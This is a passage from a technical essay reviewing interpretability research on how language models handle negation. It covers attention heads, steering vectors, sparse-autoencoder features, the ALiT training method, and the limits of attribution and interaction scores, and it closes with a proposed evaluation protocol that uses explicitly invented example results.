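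A model could answer the amphibian prompt by promoting animal words in general and then lowering the amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. It could also represent "not an amphibian", perhaps as something close to "mammal", and promote the words that fit, which they call construction.

The logit lens can help show whether a model processes negation by promoting alternatives or by suppressing the negated concept. It multiplies an internal vector by the model's output weights to show which tokens the vector makes more or less likely. For things that are not gases, the output of the middle attention layers promoted "solid". It promoted "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". There were also signs of suppression. When the negated phrase was "Europe", the same layers made "europe" and "Europeans" less likely.

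Zhou and colleagues used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to count such cases. It checked the ten most promoted tokens in each of layers 10 to 18 for any related to the negated concept, such as "solid" for "not a gas". In more than 80 percent of prompts, at least one layer had such a token. It also checked the most strongly lowered tokens for words related to the original concept, and found some in more than 30 percent of prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14. They concluded that the models both construct the negated concept and suppress the original one, with construction playing the larger part.

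The gap between 80 and 30 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Each prompt has 90 promoted tokens, and one match is enough for the prompt to count. The annotator is told to accept antonyms, incompatible categories and anything that strongly implies the negation, so many more words count as "not a gas" than as "gas". In one example from the instructions, "Remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable". Zhou and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

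They also annotated only the negated prompts. Some of the matching tokens may have come from the rest of the prompt, since "mammal" is a likely word after "animal" with or without a negation. Running the same annotation on the affirmative prompts would show how many matches depend on "not". The counts measure how often each pattern appears, not how much it contributes to the answer.

The evidence is thinner for the last step, from the constructed representation to the answer. Zhou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They searched MLP outputs from roughly layer 17 to layer 25 for features that favoured the correct answer. They inspected about 50 features for each of 20 prompts and could interpret 13 in total, from 8 of the prompts. For a list of operating systems that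 are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The tokens that the features made less likely mostly made no sense, which fits construction better than suppression.

### Later layers

Some later attention heads push the answer back towards the affirmative one. Zhou and colleagues call them shortcut heads because they promote words associated with the phrase whether or not it is negated. The model then gives answers such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". To measure this effect, the researchers switched off all attention from a chosen layer to the end of the network.

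| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With later attention off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Llama's error rate fell by about a third, from 49.5 to 32.2 percent. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they tested it on. But every model improved without any training, so the unmodified models had useful information about the negation that their final answers didn't reflect. About a third of Llama's answers were still wrong, so shortcut heads can't be the only problem.

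*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* also points to middle layers, but its results are hard to use. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentence openings and scored each pair by

$$\text{NES}=\log P(t\mid\text{affirmative})-\log P(t\mid\text{negated}),$$

where $t$ is the same target word in both cases. The score is positive when negation makes the word less likely, as it should for "Paris" after "The capital of France is not". The researchers count this as a failure. By their measure, GPT-2 failed on every sentence about capitals, although negation had made the target word about eight times less likely on average.

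Removing the most influential heads, which were mainly in layers 4 to 6, raised the score. The researchers then tried a "rescue" by inserting activations from the affirmative sentence, rather than restoring the removed ones as is normal, and the score moved even further from its original value. On an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, the average score barely changed, going from 0.762 to 0.755 after the removal and to 0.764 after the rescue. Removing random heads had little effect, so the chosen heads do seem to influence what GPT-2 predicts after a negation in the study's own sentences, but this is far from showing that they carry out the negation.

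### A favourite answer

Zhou and colleagues attribute wrong answers mainly to heads that compete with the negation mechanism, while *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* attributes them to a weakness in the mechanism itself. The paper's Seoul team studied four open models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B. They measured how much each intervention undid the negation's effect on the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers, such as "Madrid" and "Paris". A score of 100 percent would mean that the gap returned to its value without the negation.

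The route resembles the one in Llama and Mistral. In layers 8 to 11, information passes from "not" to words like "the capital of", which specify the type of answer. From there, it reaches the end of the prompt around layers 22 to 25. The direct path from "not" to the end has almost no effect (1.3 percent).

Negation shifts the model's state at the end of the prompt in much the same direction, whatever the question. The cosine similarity between a single prompt's shift and the average shift reached 0.85, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases, so the team calls this direction the negation signal.

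The signal's effect was much weaker outside the Gemma family. Subtracting it at one fixed layer in each model raised the share of original answers from 4.6 to 41.8 percent in Gemma 3 12B and from 1.1 to 11.6 percent in Qwen3.5. The share stayed at about 20 percent in Llama, where an earlier layer had a larger effect.

In Gemma 3 12B, the team found three changes that follow from the signal:

- Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
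- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons in the MLPs promote particular cities, such as "Paris".

To test these components, they restored the most important heads and neurons to their values without the negation.

| Restored components | Gap moved back | Same number of random components |
|---|---|---|
| Five attention heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
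| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% |

There were 353,280 neurons to choose from, so the effect is highly concentrated. But "promoting" only partly describes what these neurons do. When the team doubled the changes that negation makes to them, the original answer became nearly 4,000 times less likely and the alternative about three times less likely, so the alternative gained on the original mainly because the original fell further. In this experiment, suppression seems to matter more than promotion, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave construction the larger role.

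The most important finding is that the answer negation promotes doesn't depend on the answer the model has to exclude. The team searched for the part of the model's state that determines which answer of a given type it prefers, such as which city. Within each type, negation moved this part in a similar direction even when the original answers differed. Pushing the state in that direction favoured the model's most frequent answer to negated questions. The team contrasts this with accounts of human negation in which people first retrieve the original meaning and use it to decide what to rule out.

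A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose "not" lowers the logit of the original answer by 5 and raises the logit of "Paris" by 3.

| Country | Madrid, Paris, Rome without "not" | With "not" | Negated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 10, 4, 4 | 5, 7, 4 | Paris |
| France | 4, 10, 4 | 4, 8, 4 | Paris (wrong) |
| Italy | 4, 4, 13 | 4, 7, 8 | Rome (wrong) |

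The model gets Spain right. It fails on France because its top answer is the one it should exclude, and on Italy because its initial score for "Rome" is so high that lowering it by 5 isn't enough.

The drop of 5 behaves like an operator, because the answer it lowers depends on the question. The rise of 3 is a fixed contribution that is the same for every country. An interaction score would detect only the drop. If the output is the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "Paris", adding "not" changes it by −8 for Spain and by +2 for France. Subtracting the second change from the first cancels the rise and leaves −10, which is twice the drop.

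### An operator or a default

Construction, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, would make "not" more like a full operator, since it produces a new concept that depends on the negated one. However, their examples would also fit a model that promotes a fixed default. "Solid" may be the model's default state of matter, just as "Paris" may be its default capital. Negating the default would be a good test. For "not a solid", an operator should promote "gas" or "liquid", while a model with a fixed default would still promote "solid". Zhou and colleagues give no such example.

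The two studies also use different tasks. "Amphibian" is in the prompt and has a few natural alternatives, such as "mammal", so a model may be able to form a useful representation of "not an amphibian". In the other task, the model has to recall "Madrid" before it can avoid it, because the word isn't in the prompt, and thousands of other cities would be acceptable. Models may well construct an alternative when there are only a few and give a default answer when there are many.

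Their explanations of failure overlap, since whenever a model repeats its original answer, the support for that answer has outweighed the negation. They differ on whether the support is too strong or the correction too weak. The Seoul team found some evidence for a weak correction. In Gemma 3 12B, one attention head normally devotes about 36 percent of its attention to words like "Spain". Negation reduced this share to 8.6 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it didn't. The retrieval paths that the team tested did not give the original answer more support in failures than in successes in any of the four models.

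Strengthening the correction fixed only some of the failures. The team took 606 cases in which Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer and blocked retrieval through five attention heads, but the model still repeated its answer in 94.9 percent of them. Doubling the changes to the 256 neurons lowered this to 58.6 percent, and doing both lowered it to 57.6 percent. More than half of the failures therefore have another cause or need an even stronger correction. Switching off the later attention heads in these cases would help show whether the shortcuts that Zhou and colleagues found account for the rest.

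### Training a stronger correction

The Seoul team also developed a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which exaggerates the change that negation already makes. If $\ell(x)$ are the logits for the original prompt and $\ell(x_{\text{not}})$ those for the negated one, the model learns to match

$$\ell(x)+\beta\,\big[\ell(x_{\text{not}})-\ell(x)\big].$$

The team chooses the smallest multiplier $\beta$ between 1 and 20 that puts another answer as far ahead of the original as the original was ahead of its closest rival before the negation. In the Italy example, "Rome" led by 9. Negation changes "Rome" by −5 and "Paris" by +3, so a $\beta$ of 2.25 takes them to 1.75 and 10.75, which gives "Paris" a lead of 9. A more confident original answer thus gets a larger correction. The training also penalises any change in the model's predictions for ordinary prompts.

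The team trained Gemma 3 12B on one set of factual questions. On new questions from that set, the share of changed answers rose from 58.1 to 96.6 percent. The table gives results for the other five sets and compares ALiT with two standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a specific alternative answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer an alternative answer over the original. Diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

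| Training | Changed its answer | Right type | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

DPO nearly always changed the answer, but often to one of the wrong type. Supervised fine-tuning made the model rely on a few stock answers, a worse form of the problem of favouring certain answers. ALiT avoided both faults, and the model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7 percent.

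It is less clear how well ALiT deals with favourites. The team reports that the share of changed answers rose from 34.2 to 40.2 percent when the favourite was the answer to exclude, and from 53.2 to 67.1 percent otherwise. These figures don't fit the overall rates of 85.0 and 96.6 percent, which should lie between the rates for the two groups unless the team averaged them differently.

ALiT can work only if negation already moves the logits in a useful direction, so its success is consistent with the high sensitivity that Zhou and colleagues found. But the trained model may have learned just to avoid its first answer whenever a question contains a negation. A question such as "What is the capital of Spain, which is not in Asia?" would test this, because "not" doesn't apply to the capital and the answer should still be "Madrid".

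### One direction for several languages

Translation is easier for a model because it has to preserve the negation but not find an alternative answer. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found that six open models nearly always preserved whether a sentence was negative or affirmative when translating it. They then tested whether they could reverse this by changing the model's internal state.

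The researchers used 150 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, such as "She is not at the store" and "She is at the store". For each language, they averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two sentences at the negated word or phrase to get a single vector. While a model was translating new sentences, they added a multiple of this vector to the states of the source sentence at a single layer to insert a negation, or subtracted it to remove one. They counted a result as a success only if the rest of the sentence kept its meaning.

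Adding the vector inserted a negation in 60 to 99 percent of sentences, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it removed a negation in 75 to 100 percent. Random vectors of the same length typically inserted no negations and removed at most 8 percent of existing ones. The English vector also worked on the other languages, with success rates from 48 to 100 percent, but was least reliable at inserting negations.

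A single feature from a sparse autoencoder was often enough to insert or remove a negation. Nguyen and colleagues used English sentences to choose one feature for each of three models, then applied it to all four languages. The table gives the success rates for insertion and removal.

| Model | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% / 91% | 91% / 96% | 97% / 95% | 95% / 95% |
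| Qwen3.5 9B | 97% / 95% | 93% / 94% | 99% / 97% | 96% / 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% / 91% | 72% / 57% | 87% / 92% | 90% / 82% |

The vectors and the features also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, and on longer, more natural sentences, although Llama's results on those were weaker.

These features differ in what they respond to. Gemma's responds mainly to negation cues, such as "not" in English and "pas" in French, so adding it in layer 4 may be much like writing "not" into the sentence. Llama's responds more to the words in a negated context, and Qwen's responds to both.

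Chinese sentences that the models had translated without a separate "not" give better evidence that the vector carries more than the cue. The models translated one as "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion", and subtracting the vector changed this to "We want to participate in the discussion". In another, "rarely" became "often". Subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in this way in 30 of 44 cases.

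The intervention's success depended on its strength. In layer 4 of Gemma 3 4B, adding twice the average difference inserted a negation in only 9 percent of English sentences, compared with 97 percent for four times the difference and 67 percent for six times. An ordinary "not" changes the state at the negated word by only about one such difference, so the intervention doesn't exactly reproduce what normally happens.

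### How addition inside becomes reversal outside

Adding the same vector every time can produce an effect that isn't additive, because the later layers are nonlinear and the vector's effect on them depends on what else is in the state. If the model applied its output weights directly to the altered state, the vector would change each logit by the same amount in every sentence (ignoring the rescaling just before the output).

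Suppose that a state contains two numbers. The first, $p$, is the sentiment of an adjective, with 2 for "good" and −2 for "bad". The other, $n$, is a marker that is 0 normally and 1 under negation. Adding the negation vector always has the same effect, which is to raise $n$ by 1. Let $r$ be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and let four neurons compute

$$r(p-4n)-r(-p-4n)-\tfrac12 r(p+4n-4)+\tfrac12 r(-p+4n-4).$$

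Without negation, the first two neurons pass on the sentiment and the others output 0. With negation, the first two output 0 and the others pass on half the sentiment with its sign reversed. Negation therefore changes the output from 2 to −1 for "good" and from −2 to 1 for "bad". The same vector lowers the output by 3 in the first case and raises it by 3 in the second. An interaction score calculated from these outputs would be −3 for "not" with "good" and +3 for "not" with "bad".

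In this example, the vector only marks the adjective as negated, and the neurons that respond to the mark carry out the reversal. The shared directions that Zhou and colleagues, the Seoul team and Nguyen and colleagues found could all be marks of this kind. A mark also needs to be in the right place. For the longer sentences, Nguyen and colleagues chose where the negation should apply by changing only the states of the main clause.

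The vector was added to affirmative sentences and subtracted from negated ones. A further test would be to add it to a sentence that is already negated, such as "She is not at the store." If the vector only marks a sentence as negated, the translation should stay negative. If adding the vector applies negation again, the translation should mean that she is at the store.

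## From an interaction score to a claim about grammar

Interaction scores take much less work than interventions, so it is tempting to go straight from a high score for "not" and "bad" to the conclusion that a model has learned the grammar of negation. That argument needs three premises:

1. The score reflects what the model computes.
2. The computation follows the grammar of the sentence rather than the distance between words, their frequency or a stored phrase.
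3. The model does the same with new words and in new constructions.

Each premise needs its own evidence. A score can describe a model perfectly, for example, when all the model has learned is a phrase.

### Different scores for the same sentence

Two correct calculations can give different results for the same model and input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the baseline sets both inputs to 0, Integrated Gradients gives each an attribution of 1/2. If the baseline is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the attributions are 0 and 1. The results differ because the first calculation describes a change in both inputs, while the other describes a change in only the second input.

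Changing the baseline here also lowers the pairwise interaction from 1 to 0. The same can happen with words. If a sampler replaces "not" with "never", the calculation compares two negated sentences and gives a small interaction, however well the model handles negation.

The axioms behind the Shapley indices apply to the value function, which a researcher constructs from the model by deciding how to remove words, so they don't determine which baseline is right. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* concludes that these axioms are not enough to describe how an attribution method behaves. A method can satisfy them and still give a non-zero score to a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault.

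### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general negative result. Suppose someone sees only a feature's attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

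$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, or efficient, if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does the usual form of SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or methods such as LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs on nearby inputs.

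The proof uses the fact that, with a single feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the output minus the average output on the baseline. One can therefore keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and change it further away to give the attribution any value. This works for any family of models that includes piecewise linear functions, such as neural networks.

A worst case may not be representative of ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of which contained text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but not on the images.

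The theorem doesn't directly apply to interaction scores. Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features, but only for behaviour that is a sum of separate effects, and the models they construct for the proof are also sums. Every interaction in those models is zero, so the theorem leaves open whether interaction scores can detect that "not" reverses "bad".

However, it is easy to construct a similar ambiguity for interaction scores. Both of these invented models give "not" and "bad" an interaction of 3.5:

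| | No words | "not" | "bad" | "not bad" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Model B | 0 | −3.5 | −2 | −2 | 3.5 |

In Model A, "not" reverses "bad". In Model B, "not bad" is exactly as negative as "bad", and the whole interaction comes from an extreme output for "not" alone, an unusual input. Both models have the same interaction score, so telling them apart requires looking at the four outputs.

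Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the functions that fit the model's prediction and keep those that also fit the explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining functions, as a set, are less able to fit random noise. SHAP values are not informative about decision trees in general, but they are if we know that the tree is shallow. An explanation can also become informative if it holds throughout a region around the input, not just at the input itself. For negation, the equivalent would be a result that holds for many adjectives and sentences.

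### Choosing a method by testing it

These negative results rely on very few assumptions about the model, and controlled tests can supply some of the missing information. Jumelet and Zuidema found baselines that let the Shapley indices recover a known rule perfectly. Researchers can use such a test to choose a method, but the choice may not carry over to a larger model. This is the attribution generalisation problem.

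One could reduce that risk by fine-tuning two copies of the model of interest to follow known rules. One copy would train on labels that reverse adjectives after "not", and the other on labels that treat "not" as just another negative word. A method that can't tell the copies apart isn't suitable for the original model. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the method will work on the original, since fine-tuning may produce a simpler mechanism than ordinary training does.

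Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5 percent can change the output by at least 1 percent, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. By their formula, five random checks of one feature would detect such a change with 92 percent probability and no false alarms. Checking ten features together would take about 20,000 checks.

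Studying negation takes far fewer queries because the question is about particular sentences. For a single sentence, the four outputs used to compute the interaction score are enough, so a paper that reports the score should report those outputs too.

### Ruling out a stored phrase

Even if the score describes the model correctly, it may come from a stored phrase. Singhvi and colleagues found high scores inside idioms, probably for this reason.

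The simplest control is to use adjectives that rarely or never follow "not" in the training text. If the model relies on stored phrases, "not" should affect these much less than common adjectives of the same strength. Finding such adjectives requires a model with public training text. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues chose GPT-J for this reason in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), and confirmed that their invented adjectives, such as "cormasive", never occurred in its training data. Tokenizers usually split rare words into several tokens, so a removal method has to remove all of a word's tokens together.

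Invented adjectives rule out storage more firmly, but they have no sentiment for "not" to reverse unless the prompt defines them. One version of the prompt can define "cormasive" as "thrilling", and a second can define it as "tedious". The phrase "not cormasive" is the same in both, so a stored meaning can't explain why the model treats it as criticism in the first version and praise in the second.

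The definition can also affect the output directly, because "thrilling" makes any review sound better. This effect pushes the output the same way with and without "not", which makes a reversal harder to detect. A reversal with invented words is therefore strong evidence. If no reversal appears, the model may simply not have connected the word to its definition.

The distance between "not" and the adjective needs a separate control. The earlier sentences about the advertised film are one example, since they keep the two three words apart and change only whether "not" applies to the adjective.

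### When the parse is part of the method

Some methods use a parse to calculate the explanation, so their results can't be evidence that the model uses the parse. *SYNTAXSHAP* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) adapts the Shapley value to explain how much each word contributes to a model's next-word prediction. It averages over only the contexts that fit a dependency tree from spaCy, rather than all contexts. A context that includes a word from one level of the tree must also include every word from the levels above it.

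A model that outputs 0 for an empty input and 1 for any other shows why this is circular. It treats all words alike and has no grammar. Adding a word to an empty context raises the output by 1, and adding a word to any other context leaves it unchanged. In "this movie was not bad", spaCy puts "was" at the top, "movie", "not" and "bad" below it, and "this" below "movie".

| Word | Level in the tree | Contexts used | SyntaxShap | Shapley value |
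|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| movie, not, bad | 2 | 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| this | 3 | 9 | 1/9 | 1/5 |

The ordinary Shapley value correctly gives every word the same score. The SyntaxShap scores follow the tree, but only because the tree determines how many contexts each word gets. A weighted version also divides each score by the word's level, which makes the differences larger. Methods that score only the phrases in a parse have a similar problem, since they can't report a grouping that the parse doesn't contain.

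Amara and colleagues argue that taking syntax into account makes explanations more faithful. If this were true of many models, it could be indirect evidence that models use syntax, though they don't present their scores as proof of that. On Mistral 7B, their explanations were more faithful than those of the other methods, but on GPT-2, removing one word at a time often did better.

It is also unclear how well their measures capture faithfulness. On one measure, where lower is better, estimated Shapley values for Mistral scored 0.684 on sentences with negation, while random scores got 0.574. A useful control would be to give SyntaxShap an incorrect tree of the same shape. If the explanations were just as faithful, the correct parse would not be the reason for the improvement.

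### From one sentence to a rule

A single success, such as a positive prediction for "this movie was not bad", is almost no evidence of how often a model succeeds. At 95 percent confidence, it rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. If a model gets 60 out of 60 randomly chosen adjectives right, its failure rate is below 5 percent at the same confidence level. The sample size is the number of adjectives, since a thousand sentences with "bad" provide no information about other words.

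The choice of statistic matters as well. The slope test assumes a straight line, but a simpler statistic only compares two groups of adjectives that people have rated as positive or negative:

$$R=\frac{\bar v(\text{not, positive})-\bar v(\text{not, negative})}{\bar v(\text{positive})-\bar v(\text{negative})}.$$

The bars denote averages over the adjectives in a group. $R$ can be read like $\lambda$ in the slope test, so it is 1 if "not" only adds a fixed amount to the output and negative if "not" reverses the difference between the groups. With the earlier outputs for "good" and "bad", $R$ is $(-1-1)/(2+2)=-0.5$. Because human ratings define the groups, random errors in the outputs for single words tend to average out. Signed interaction scores contain the same information, since dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by the same denominator gives $R-1$.

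A model that does well on new words may not be applying a rule. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether GPT-J forms nouns from invented adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness", and compared its choices with those of simple models that either learned rules or worked by analogy with remembered words. For adjectives with regular endings, such as "-ish", which nearly always takes "-ness", both kinds of model matched GPT-J equally well. For the less regular "-ous", the best analogical model matched 70.3 percent of GPT-J's choices and the best rule-based model 65.7 percent. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8 and 66.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

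Adding "not" to an adjective is at least as regular as adding "-ness" to a word like "selfish", so success with new adjectives could reflect either a rule or analogy. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-J's preferences depended on how often individual words occurred in its training text, even for regular endings, which analogy explains better than a rule does. A similar test for negation could help tell the two apart by checking whether "not" works better on adjectives that resemble those it often precedes. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to conclude that a model behaves as the rule requires than that it has the rule.

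Grammatical rules also have limits. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, found that larger models could extend familiar patterns to invented words but didn't reliably avoid combinations that English speakers avoid. For example, people say "the cat is asleep" and "the sleeping cat", but not "the asleep cat". The researchers paired "asleep" with "sleeping" and similar words so that meaning alone couldn't explain a difference. Negative affixes have similar restrictions, since "unhappy" is a word and "unsad" isn't, while the most important limit on "not" is its scope.

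### What a low score can mean

Concluding from a low score that a model hasn't learned negation is just as risky. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in a pairwise average, as they do in double negation. Later attention heads can also mask a mechanism that works. When Zhou and colleagues skipped the later layers of Mistral-7B and read its answer from an earlier one, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45.2 to 61.6 percent. A score based on the model's final answer would miss that mechanism, but one based on logits might detect it, since "not" usually moved the logits in the right direction.

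For the same reason, a word can have a high score when the model appears to ignore it. Amara and colleagues collected 22 cases in which Mistral 7B's prediction didn't respect a negation, such as "A father is not a father". Their method ranked the negation as the most important word in over 80 percent of them. They saw this as a mismatch between the model's reasoning and ours. But the score can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong, because "not" can make "father" much less likely and still leave it as the most likely word.

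Masking shouldn't be used to excuse every failure. Anyone who claims that a model has a hidden mechanism for negation should locate it and show by intervention that it can produce the right answers. The intervention must also leave answers to affirmative prompts correct. Otherwise it may just push the model towards the other answer on every prompt, which would raise accuracy on negated prompts even if the model ignored the negation.

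### A test of one claim

The following proposed protocol tests the claim "this model reverses adjectives under 'not'" for a language model with public training text. The example results are invented.

1. Choose the output. Follow each test sentence with "Overall, the film was" and take the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "terrible". Don't use either word as a test adjective.
2. Choose the adjectives. Take 60 that often follow "not" in the training text and 60 that never do, with equal numbers of positive and negative words of similar strength. Add 20 invented adjectives, each with a positive definition in one prompt and a negative one in another.
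3. Put every adjective into three sentences, each with and without "not": "The film was (not) ...", "The advertised film was (not) in fact ..." and "The film that was (not) advertised was ...".
4. Check the sentences without "not". If the model gets an adjective's sentiment wrong there, drop the adjective before looking at any negated sentence.
5. Calculate $R$ separately for each set of adjectives and each sentence. Get a 95 percent confidence interval by resampling the adjectives many times.

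This takes 960 runs of the model, slightly fewer than exact Shapley interactions need for one ten-token sentence. Whether the claim holds depends on the results for the 60 adjectives that never follow "not" in the training text, because these adjectives have real meanings but the model can't have stored the phrases that combine them with "not".

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| $R$ is below 0 for these adjectives when "not" applies to them, and near 1 when it applies to "advertised" | The claim passes |
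| $R$ is below 0 for them in all three sentences | The model reverses nearby adjectives and ignores scope |
| $R$ is above 0 for them in "The film was (not) ..." | The claim is false |
| $R$ is above 0 for them but below 0 for the common adjectives | The claim is false, and the model probably relies on stored phrases |
| The confidence interval for $R$ in "The film was (not) ..." includes 0 | The test is inconclusive |

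The model doesn't have to reach −1 to pass, since human negation is also weaker than full reversal. A failure refutes the claim about the model's output, but the model could still contain a mechanism whose effect is masked.

Suppose the average output is 1.5 for the positive adjectives among the 60 and −1.5 for the negative ones, and adding "not" changes these averages to 0.2 and −1.0. The difference between them falls from 3 to 1.2, so $R = 1.2/3 = 0.4$. If the confidence interval for $R$ runs from 0.25 to 0.55, the claim is false, whatever the signs of the interaction scores.
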